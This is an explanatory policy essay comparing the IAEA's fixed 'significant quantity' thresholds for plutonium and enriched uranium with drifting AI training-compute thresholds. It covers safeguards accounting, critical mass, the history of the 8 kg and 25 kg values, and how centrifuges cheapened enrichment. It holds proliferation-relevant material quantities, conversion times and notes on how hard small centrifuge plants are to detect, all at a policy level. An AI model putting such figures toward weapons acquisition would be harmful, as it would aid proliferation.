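# Fixed nuclear material thresholds and drifting AI compute thresholds

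## Two kinds of control threshold

Governments control some dangerous technologies by choosing a number and attaching duties or prohibitions to it. For nuclear material, the number is a mass. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists a "significant quantity" (SQ) of 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), and the agency plans inspections around those figures. For artificial intelligence, the number is a count of arithmetic operations. The European Union places special duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, and rules in the United States have used a threshold of 10^26.

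Eight kilograms of plutonium is equally hazardous every year because the physics of the nucleus doesn't change. The IAEA still uses the uranium values it published in 1980, as Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, citing the nuclear analyst Ed Lyman. By contrast, 10^26 FLOP can train a more capable model each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient training methods. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of the field. He attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

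### Fissile material and safeguards

A nuclear explosive works by a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei. An isotope is fissile if neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split it. The fissile isotopes that matter most for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. A state that wants a uranium bomb has to use an enrichment plant to raise the share of uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched (HEU) from 20% uranium-235 upward. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms in reactors when a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium from the spent fuel.

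The scarce part of a bomb is the metal at its core. The IAEA estimates that a state with every other component built and tested could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon parts in 7 to 10 days. The same state would need 3 to 12 months if it started with uranium containing less than 20% U-235, mostly for further enrichment.

The IAEA uses safeguards to check that states keep their promises about this material. Under a comprehensive agreement, safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they find, take samples, and put seals and surveillance on stores. They cannot physically stop a government from taking its own plutonium, but the agency expects the risk of early detection to deter it.

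IAEA inspectors use the significant quantity (SQ) to determine how large a loss they must be able to detect. It is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. At each plant, inspectors need to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more during the accounting period, whether in a single removal or in many small ones. Moore explains that the SQ is a planning figure for inspections, although people often describe it as the minimum needed for a bomb. He calculates that if the agency cut the plutonium value from 8 kg to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Amounts below one SQ are still subject to oversight. Even 3 kg of plutonium goes into the accounts, unless the state asks for one of the limited exemptions.

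### Training, and what a FLOP count measures

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer repeatedly passes data through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

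One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication or addition. Training compute is the total number of these steps used in training. It is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

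For most language models a short rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting the work on one token. Passing it through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to find the adjustments takes about twice as many again, which makes six, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, works through a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Six times 3.8 × 10^9 times 3.3 × 10^12 is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thirteen-hundredth of the way to 10^26. A model with 500 billion parameters would arrive at 10^26 after about 33 trillion tokens. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those the rule counts only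 the active ones.)

One can also calculate the same total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that peak it achieves. If a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and reaches 40% of that in practice, 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. That is about 69 million chip-hours, or some 7,900 years on a single chip. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 chips for 10^26 FLOP and about 3,200 for 10^25 FLOP.

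| Training compute | Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | Chips for 90 days at 30% | at 40% | at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 4,300 | 3,200 | 2,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 43,000 | 32,000 | 26,000 |

The speed is the Nvidia H100's, rounded up slightly from 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The 40% is the midpoint of the 30–50% range that Epoch AI gives as typical for large training runs, where memory and network delays keep chips below their peak speed. The calculation assumes that every chip runs for the whole 90 days, and it excludes failed runs and experiments. Faster chips would proportionally reduce the number needed.

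At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume for renting an H100, 69 million chip-hours cost about $125 million. They put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million, which is probably too low because, by the same arithmetic, it would require a utilisation of about 70%. Either way, this is a large industrial undertaking. With Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling, 32,000 H100s draw about 44 megawatts. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

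### Triggering attention and limiting access

Some thresholds trigger scrutiny, so whoever crosses them must report, submit to inspection or run tests. Others limit access through a ban, a licence or an export control.

The SQ serves the first purpose. In the nuclear system, much of the second is left to separate instruments, mainly the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states to which the IAEA does not belong. The guidelines set conditions for each transfer of listed materials, plants and equipment.

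The AI laws also set thresholds of the attention kind. Above 10^25 FLOP, a developer in the EU must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers above 10^26 to notify the government and share their safety test results. These duties are heavier than filling in a customs form, but neither rule requires a developer to get permission to train a larger model. The European Commission can request that a company recall a model from the market, but a high operation count alone does not trigger such a request.

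Proposals to limit access mostly target chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets the goal of treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium" to keep them from rogue actors. Compute controls would then have a role like that of the supplier guidelines for nuclear exports, which is much more demanding than determining who must file a notification.

Drift in a compute threshold causes different problems depending on whether the threshold triggers reporting or a ban. If the compute needed for some dangerous capability falls by a factor of ten, a regulator relying on a reporting rule will no longer be told about models that have the capability but now fall below the threshold. Under a ban, developers may lawfully build what the ban was meant to prevent, and a legislature that lowers the threshold to stop them also outlaws many harmless models. Heim and Koessler draw a similar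 conclusion from the imprecision of compute as a measure. They want it to serve only as an "initial filter", with closer tests of the model determining what precautions a developer must take. Those tests can clear harmless models above the threshold, but nobody is obliged to examine a dangerous model below it.

### Constituent and proxy

Inspectors who weigh plutonium are measuring part of the hazard itself, because plutonium is the material that would explode. Compute is a proxy for the hazard, since a developer uses it to make the model and none of it remains in the model afterwards.

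Comparisons between AI and uranium often blur this distinction. *Superintelligence Strategy* likens the effect of compute on capability to the effect of fissile material on a weapon's yield. An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws the parallel more carefully. It compares chips, which do the processing, to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants, and data to the material being processed. If that is right, a FLOP count corresponds to separative work, the standard measure of the effort that goes into enriching uranium, and the nuclear equivalent of the AI laws would be a threshold based on that effort rather than on the product, as the SQ is.

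Heim and Koessler trace several links between compute and harm. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the first holds only for a given architecture and training method. A strength of compute as a measure is that, with the method fixed, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model. But when the method improves, the same compute yields a lower loss, so the threshold in effect moves even though the law hasn't changed. Heim and Koessler recognized this in 2024 and expected the change to be gradual.

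Compute serves as a proxy for capability mainly because a developer can work out the compute for a training run before it starts, whereas nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not yet exist. Nuclear inspectors do not need a proxy, because they can measure the material they worry about directly. Their threshold is also somewhat flexible (the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, on different assumptions about the adversary), but it sits near a real step, between not having a bomb and having one. AI has no such step so far, and nothing in particular happens to a model at 10^26 FLOP. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises continuously with performance.

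Plutonium is also easier for an outsider to measure than training compute. An inspector can weigh and assay a container of plutonium without knowing its history, but an outsider with a finished model has to estimate the compute from whatever the developer has published, and the estimate can be very rough. Epoch AI puts its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in its least certain class, where the true figure may be about 31 times higher or lower. That margin is wider than the gap between the European and American thresholds. The developer can work out the figure far more accurately from its logs, so a compute threshold depends on honest reporting or on access to the data centre.

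The nuclear comparison is weakest on copying. A state that wants ten weapons needs roughly ten times the material it needs for one. An AI developer uses the training compute only once, and anyone who obtains the resulting file of parameters, also called weights, can make as many copies as they have storage for. Running the model takes much less compute than training it did. Once the weights are public, a person with moderate skill in machine learning can skip the training, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious parallel to this in nuclear proliferation. The nearest candidate would be a leaked weapon design, but a design has often not been enough, because its holder still needs plutonium or HEU.

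## How the IAEA's significant quantity is set, and how much of it is physics

The IAEA assigns an SQ to each kind of nuclear material and sorts the materials by how close they are to being usable in a weapon. A state can make direct-use material into weapon parts without enriching it further or irradiating it in a reactor first. Indirect-use material needs one of those steps. The IAEA's current glossary has these values:

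| Material | Category | One SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| HEU (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes of thorium |

Thorium is a natural metal that turns into fissile uranium-233 in a reactor, and depleted uranium is what an enrichment plant leaves over. For enriched uranium, the SQ counts only the uranium-235 in the metal, so 50 kg of uranium enriched to 50% amounts to one SQ. For plutonium it counts the whole element. A kilogram from a power reactor therefore counts the same as a kilogram made for weapons, although the mix of isotopes differs. (The one exception is plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238,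 which engineers use as a heat source in small generators.)

Some of these are plainly round numbers. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contains about 71 kg of uranium-235, which the IAEA treats as equal to 75 kg. The list of materials also reflects a judgement. Neptunium and americium have no SQ because in 1999 the IAEA's board considered neptunium a much lower proliferation risk than uranium or plutonium, and saw practically no risk from americium at the time. Instead, the agency wrote to 39 states to ask for annual information about their stocks.

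### Critical mass, losses and skill

The IAEA warns against confusing SQs with critical masses. A critical mass is the smallest mass of a fissile material that sustains a chain reaction under stated conditions. A splitting nucleus releases two or three neutrons. Some split other nuclei, some are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, and some escape through the surface. A small lump has a large surface area for its volume, so too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. At the critical mass, each fission leads on average to exactly one more.

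The conditions matter a great deal. A sphere has a lower critical mass than a flat plate, because it has less surface. A surrounding material that reflects neutrons back lowers the critical mass, and diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 raises it. The effect of density is the easiest to work out. If the same atoms sit closer together, a neutron travels a shorter distance before it meets one. That distance is inversely proportional to the density, and the critical radius of a sphere is a fixed multiple of it. So, with the other conditions unchanged:

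critical radius ∝ 1 / density

critical mass ∝ density × radius³ ∝ 1 / density²

Critical mass is calculated from nuclear constants, which are the same in every country and every decade. The calculation also requires the material's density, shape, isotopes and surroundings, and some of those depend on who is making the device. For example, metal that is 10% denser has a critical mass about 17% lower.

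The IAEA then adds an allowance for losses, because converting plutonium or uranium to metal and shaping it leaves some of the material behind in scrap and residues. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, write in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995) that government officials usually took five to six kilograms of plutonium as the minimum for a simple first weapon, and that the IAEA added enough for losses to reach eight. On those figures, losses account for roughly a quarter to three-eighths of the SQ. Cochran and Paine think it imprudent to include losses at all, since a state could recover much of the lost material.

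The assumption about skill leaves the most room for disagreement. The experts who recommended the values to the IAEA assumed a state making its first nuclear weapon. The agency acknowledged that established nuclear powers could use less material, through "highly sophisticated techniques", but treated these as special cases. The US Department of Energy used the same physics but assumed a different adversary when it set its value of 4 kg for plutonium.

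### From a 1967 report to the 1980 glossary

The plutonium figure is older than the term "significant quantity" in its present technical sense. Cochran and Paine found that the IAEA's source for the direct-use values was a 1967 United Nations report on the effects of nuclear weapons. A few years later, the agency drew up the model for its agreements with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That document defined the aim of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but did not specify how much was significant or how soon was timely.

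The IAEA asked a panel of technical specialists, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, to fill these gaps. The panel decided it needed four numbers: the quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. It submitted estimates in 1977. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the panel carefully described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them on those terms. The uranium values appeared in the first safeguards glossary in 1980, and the IAEA kept them when it replaced the glossary's 2001 edition in 2022.

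In November 2025, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists published an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) about a newly declassified document, nearly 50 years old, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comments on a State Department cable about IAEA safeguards. The cable proposed several numerical criteria for safeguarding plutonium and uranium. A declassified NRC paper, apparently the same document, describes a hurried process. The State Department wanted a position on record before talks in Europe, revised the draft for three weeks without the NRC, and sent it without the commission's clearance two days before the talks began. The United States was evidently pressing for numerical criteria at the time, but this does not establish that the IAEA took its values from the cable.

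### The 20% line

The critical mass of uranium rises smoothly as the share of uranium-235 falls, with no jump at 20%. A nuclear explosive is impossible at the enrichment of ordinary power-reactor fuel, which is below 5%. As enrichment falls toward that level, weapons become impractical at some point, and governments agreed to draw the line at 20%. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) attribute the 20% line to technical studies, and American regulators and the IAEA then wrote it into their rules.

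The rules do change abruptly at that point. For example, 200 kg of uranium enriched to exactly 20% contains 40 kg of uranium-235, which is 1.6 SQ of direct-use material. At 19.9%, the same 200 kg contains almost as much uranium-235 but counts as only about half an SQ of indirect-use material.

The IAEA can't justify the larger allowance by the amount of uranium-235, but it can by the time a state would need for further enrichment, during which inspectors might notice. Cochran calculates that one SQ of uranium at the 20 percent line, 375 kg of metal, would yield about three SQs of HEU after further enrichment. The 75 kg value therefore depends on how slow and difficult that enrichment is, and enrichment has become far cheaper since 1980.

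For decades the exact position of the line made little practical difference, because few reactors used fuel close to it. Many designs for small reactors now call for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), enriched to between 10% and just under 20%. In June 2024, Lyman and four colleagues, including the physicist Richard Garwin, published an analysis in *Science* which found that a state or group could use HALEU in a weapon without enriching it further (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2024, *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel*). The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, replied that it was "unconvinced" that the fuel could lead to a surge in proliferation (Salem, 2024, *ANS blasts Science over weaponizable HALEU story*).

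The two camps are somewhat closer than this exchange suggests. American national laboratories have called the direct use of HALEU in weapons impractical but not impossible, according to Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*. Lyman objects that the rules never place HALEU in Category I, the class of material that needs the strictest physical protection, however much of it a site has. He argues that once a stock of HALEU contains about 20 kg of uranium-235, operators should protect it much as they would a Category I quantity of HEU or plutonium. A tonne of uranium enriched to just under 20% contains nearly 200 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts that as fewer than three SQs, but it is about ten times Lyman's threshold.

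Lyman's 20 kg is a figure for physical protection, which guards against theft, so it can't directly replace the IAEA's 75 kg, which is for safeguards against diversion by a state. Still, if he is right about the material, the SQ looks nearly four times too high for uranium just below 20% enrichment. Both sides asked for an official assessment, according to the NNSA, the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the agency's administrator was finalising plans to commission one from the National Academies. The administrator listed the relevant factors as the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel, but a single cut-off at 20% takes account only of enrichment.

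### Timeliness goals and material balances

Inspectors use the SQ together with a time limit. For each form of material, the IAEA sets a goal for how soon inspectors should be able to detect an abrupt diversion, in which a state removes an SQ at once. It sets these goals starting from its estimates of how long a state would need to make finished metal parts. The conversion times below come from the IAEA's current glossary, and the goals come from the earlier edition that Cochran quotes.

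| Starting material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds, mixtures and scrap of the same materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20%, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A site that holds more than an SQ of separated plutonium would thus need a check about once a month, and a store of fresh power-reactor fuel about once a year. Cochran points out that a month is longer than the IAEA's own estimate for converting metal. He also considers the whole schedule too short to be of much use, since the agency's staff would barely have time to report to its board, let alone for the board to report to the UN Security Council. He adds that inspectors came less often than the goals required because money was short and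 member states resisted.

These goals are defaults. The agency allows longer intervals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, and it now designs a separate approach for each state. Those approaches still use the SQ as their unit. To work out how a state might acquire a weapon, an analyst traces the steps by which it could obtain one SQ in metallic form.

Frequent visits do little against a state that removes small amounts over many months. For that, inspectors rely on the material balance, which works like a stocktaking in a shop. At the end of each period, usually a year, the operator measures everything on site, and inspectors compare the result with what the books imply:

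material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

According to Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, the agency gives more weight in its evaluations to this yearly check on quantity than to the check on timeliness.

At a power reactor the balance is simple, because inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies. At a plant that handles plutonium as powder or in solution, the difference between recorded and measured material is almost never zero, because some material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. The inspector has to decide whether a shortfall is noise or theft, and the size of the SQ affects that decision. Suppose the agency wants a 95% chance of detecting the loss of one SQ and accepts a false alarm in 5% of balances. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the balance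 can be at most the SQ divided by 3.3, or about 2.4 kg for an SQ of 8 kg of plutonium.

Measuring that well is difficult at large plants. Cochran estimated that the typical difference at reprocessing plants is 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium passing through. A pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium, so its yearly difference is 4 to 8 kg, up to a full SQ. Some commercial plants are ten times larger. The IAEA also has cameras and seals, but Cochran and Paine doubt that these would reliably expose a diversion carefully planned by a plant's own operators.

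Cochran and Paine use a simplified fuel factory to show how the choice of SQ changes what inspectors do. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium stays behind in the factory's equipment, and the operator can measure it only to within 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year and reaches 7.5 kg after five years. With an SQ of 8 kg, the IAEA would become seriously concerned only at about that point, but with an SQ of 1 kg, it would have to ask the operator to shut down and clean out the equipment within the first year.

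### The case for a smaller number

In an August 1994 letter, Cochran and Paine asked Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, to cut the direct-use values about eightfold, to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kg for the uranium-235 in HEU. German police had recently seized plutonium that smugglers were believed to have brought from Russia, and newspapers were using figures of 6 to 10 kg to explain how far the seized amounts fell short of what a bomb needs.

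Cochran and Paine argue mainly that the IAEA assumes too little skill. The IAEA bases its values on a beginner with 1945 technology. They think even that beginner would need less than 8 kg, and that many of the states under inspection are far more capable. Japan and Germany have advanced nuclear industries, and much of the relevant knowledge has long been in the open literature. Cochran and Paine also object to treating the minimum for one weapon as the amount inspectors should be able to detect. A state could take a little from each of several plants, so a cautious agency would set its figure for any one plant well below that minimum.

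American regulators were already using smaller numbers for other purposes. The NRC requires its strictest security and accounting from any licensee that holds a "formula quantity". A licensee reaches that quantity when the grams of uranium-235 in its HEU, plus 2.5 times its grams of plutonium and uranium-233, total at least 5,000, so 2 kg of plutonium is enough on its own.

| Threshold | What it is for | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in HEU |
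|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | Detecting diversion by a state | 8 kg | 25 kg |
| US Energy Department's counterpart | The department's own planning | 4 kg | — |
| NRC formula quantity | Strictest security at licensed sites | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| Cochran and Paine's proposal | Replacing the IAEA value | 1 kg | 3 kg |

The American figures only partly support Cochran and Paine. A guard force can protect 2 kg about as easily as 8 kg, but an inspector needs far better instruments to detect a loss of 2 kg from a large plant than a loss of 8 kg. The NRC can therefore set a cautiously low threshold, at a level the IAEA may be unable to measure.

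Experts who commented at the time mostly agreed that 8 kg was too high but disagreed about how far to lower it. Garwin told the *New York Times* that the plutonium value should fall to 4 kg and perhaps somewhat lower. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at the Los Alamos laboratory for two decades, opposed any cut. He accepted that sophisticated designers needed less material but doubted that terrorists could match them, and he called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". His doubt is reasonable when the concern is theft, but it is less relevant to the IAEA, which inspects states, including some with excellent engineers.

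Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, whose later review (2016) Moore cites, compared the SQs of different materials with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that the present values may leave some materials under-regulated and impose disproportionately tight accounting on others. If so, a revision could raise some values as well as lower others, which could save inspectors some work as well as add to it.

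### What a lower value would cost

The IAEA did not much dispute the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." The agency was then spending $68 million a year on inspections, with 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities, and Kyd thought that spending could easily double if the agency had to account for smaller losses.

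A few weeks later, the head of the safeguards department formally replied to Cochran and Paine. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly and had never found enough reason to change them, after weighing the mass, the isotopes, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections. Cost has nothing to do with whether 4 kg of plutonium is enough for a weapon, so by including it the agency in effect conceded that the SQ is partly a decision about how much inspection to pay for.

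He also made a better point in his letter, that inspectors have some chance of noticing the loss of any amount, even one below 8 kg. The statistical example above partly supports him. With a balance just precise enough to reveal a loss of 8 kg 95% of the time, inspectors would notice a loss of 4 kg about half the time, and a state would have to be quite reckless to accept those odds. But inspectors would notice a loss of 1 kg only about 11% of the time, and 5% of balances would raise an alarm even if nothing were missing. The agency's reply therefore works fairly well against Garwin's 4 kg but badly against Cochran and Paine's 1 kg.

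The argument over the cost of a lower SQ has changed little in thirty years. Moore estimates that a value of 4 kg would mean about twice as many inspections, but this covers only inspection frequency. Operators of plants that handle plutonium in bulk would also have to halve their measurement error. In 1994, an executive of British Nuclear Fuels' American subsidiary protested that refitting the industry for smaller quantities would be ruinously expensive, and she suspected that the real aim was to shut down reprocessing. Moore describes the IAEA as chronically underfunded, which makes any change to the SQ politically charged among the states that fund the agency. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), published by the IAEA, reports a growing safeguards workload and continuing budget constraints. Moore still wants the agency's members to keep asking whether the present values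 leave a gap in the system that is too dangerous to tolerate.

The number is therefore a convention, but physics limits how wrong it can be. The largest cut Cochran and Paine proposed was about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium, and they based it on techniques that, by their account, American weapon designers had mastered by the early 1950s. The 1977 panel could have reached the same figure by the same reasoning, and so could a panel today. Knowledge spreads, so the assumption that the bomb-maker is a beginner has probably become less realistic since 1977. That is a reason to move the value closer to the physical minimum, which does not change. If member states agreed to pay for an SQ of 4 kg or even 1 kg, they would not have to lower it again the following year.

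## How enrichment became cheaper while the quantity stayed the same

The IAEA's uranium values have not changed since 1980, but enrichment technology has changed a great deal over the atomic age. Enriching uranium for one weapon now takes about a fiftieth of the electricity that large Cold War plants used. This is the closest nuclear counterpart to algorithmic progress in AI. It made the material cheaper to obtain but did not reduce the amount a weapon needs.

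### Separative work

An enrichment plant splits its uranium into two streams. The product has a higher share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the tails have a lower one. The difficulty depends on how much uranium passes through and how far apart the plant pushes the two streams. Engineers combine both in one measure, separative work. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give its definition, which rests on a function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived. The function assigns a value to each kilogram of uranium according to its share x of uranium-235:

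V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets closer to either pure isotope. Multiplying it by the mass of each stream gives the stream's total value, and then:

separative work = value of product + value of tails − value of feed

The result is in separative work units (SWU), which measure effort rather than energy and do not depend on the machine. A given enrichment job therefore takes the same number of SWU in a plant from 1945 as in one from 2026.

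Cochran quotes an estimate by the safeguards analyst Marvin Miller that 5,000 SWU are enough to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium. The formula gives about 4,800 SWU if the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235, and about 5,700 if they contain 0.2%. One SQ is slightly larger because the IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235, or nearly 28 kg of 90% enriched uranium. Producing that much takes 5,400 to 6,300 SWU, so 5,000 is a reasonable round figure for one SQ, though a little low.

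The range exists because operators can choose to use less natural uranium by doing more separative work, which leaves less uranium-235 in the tails. Early plants often left about 0.30%, while Russian plants now go down to 0.10%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. For one SQ of 90% uranium, that difference cuts the natural uranium required from about 6.1 tonnes to 4.1. The IAEA's value for natural uranium, 10 tonnes, is therefore more exposed to technical progress than its value for HEU. The saving is limited, however, because 25 kg of uranium-235 can't come from less than about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium.

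### From diffusion to centrifuges

The large American plants of the Cold War used gaseous diffusion. Compressors push a uranium gas through porous membranes, and the molecules containing uranium-235, which are about 1% lighter, get through slightly more often. Each pass separates so little that the plant has to repeat it more than a thousand times. A gas centrifuge separates far more in one pass by spinning the gas at very high speed, which presses the heavier molecules towards the wall. Scientists in the wartime Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but could not make them run reliably, and they came into use only in the 1960s.

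| Method | Electricity per SWU | Electricity for 5,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation, 1940s | about 24,000 kWh | 120 million kWh |
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 kWh | 12 million kWh |
| Modern gas centrifuge | 50 kWh | 250,000 kWh |

Switching from diffusion to centrifuges cut the electricity needed for one SQ by 98%, from 12 million kWh to 250,000 kWh. Spread evenly over a year, that is a drop from a constant draw of about 1,400 kilowatts to about 29. The figures per SWU come from the World Nuclear Association, which estimates that the electromagnetic method, used to produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, consumed roughly ten times as much electricity as diffusion. At the March 2022 spot price of $92 per SWU, the separative work in one SQ was worth about $460,000.

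A state's first centrifuges would be less efficient than those in a modern commercial plant. Miller estimated that a 5,000-SWU plant with an older type of machine would need less than 100 kilowatts. At 100 kilowatts, it would use about 175 kWh per SWU, a fourteenth of the figure for diffusion.

Suppose a government in the 1950s had defined a dangerous enrichment plant as one that used at least 12 million kWh of electricity a year, because a diffusion plant needs that much to produce one SQ. A modern centrifuge plant could stay just under the limit and produce nearly 50 SQs a year. A compute threshold has the same weakness, because better algorithms reduce the number of FLOP needed for a given capability. FLOP and SWU both measure effort, but FLOP are more like kilowatt-hours in this respect, since the number of SWU needed for an SQ stays the same when centrifuges improve.

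The nuclear gain also came mostly from one large step, the switch from diffusion to centrifuges. The switch was slow because owners kept their old plants running for decades. The last American diffusion plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, closed only in 2013. By 2024, all but two of the world's significant enrichment plants used centrifuges, according to Friess, Kütt and colleagues in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*.

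### Smaller plants and harder inspections

A diffusion plant is hard to hide because it consumes about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor. A typical centrifuge plant consumes about 160, which Wood and colleagues compare to an average food-service building. Miller put the floor area of his 5,000-SWU centrifuge plant at about 500 square metres, slightly more than a basketball court. Such a plant also leaks very little gas, so inspectors have little chance of finding one unless they already know where to look.

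Declared plants became a problem too. After a change in what it produces, a diffusion plant takes months to reach full production, while a centrifuge plant takes hours. A state that switched a centrifuge plant from fuel to weapons material could therefore have some before other governments agreed on a response. Fuelling a reactor also takes far more enrichment capacity than making a weapon. A large power reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year, enough to produce 28 SQs. Any country with a reactor therefore has a legitimate reason to want a centrifuge plant, so governments can't treat one as evidence of a weapons programme.

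Inspectors did gain one powerful tool in 1995, when the IAEA began sampling the particles that settle on surfaces inside enrichment plants. Miller thought this had dramatically improved the agency's chances of catching a declared plant that secretly makes HEU. In 2003, inspectors in Iran found traces of HEU that suggested some of the equipment had come from abroad.

The foreign source was the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for the European enrichment company Urenco in the 1970s and copied its centrifuge blueprints. He used them to build the plant that fuelled Pakistan's first bomb, then sold parts and drawings to Iran and Libya. Governments that had worried mainly about whole plants now had to consider components, drawings and unemployed engineers too. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to maintain strict export controls and criminalize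 such private trade. Wood and colleagues call it important but imperfect, and hard for poor states to implement.

### Kemp's case against supply-side control

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks export controls stopped being able to prevent the spread of centrifuges decades ago. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls can restrict. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes his comparison of two plants. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge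 plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

Kemp credits states' growing abilities rather than the usual explanation, technical progress. "The technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static," he writes in a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). After the 1960s, ordinary machine tools and engineering education improved enough that states could build the simple centrifuge without any advance in its design. On this account, export controls would weaken even if centrifuge research stopped. Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons, especially the security threats they face.

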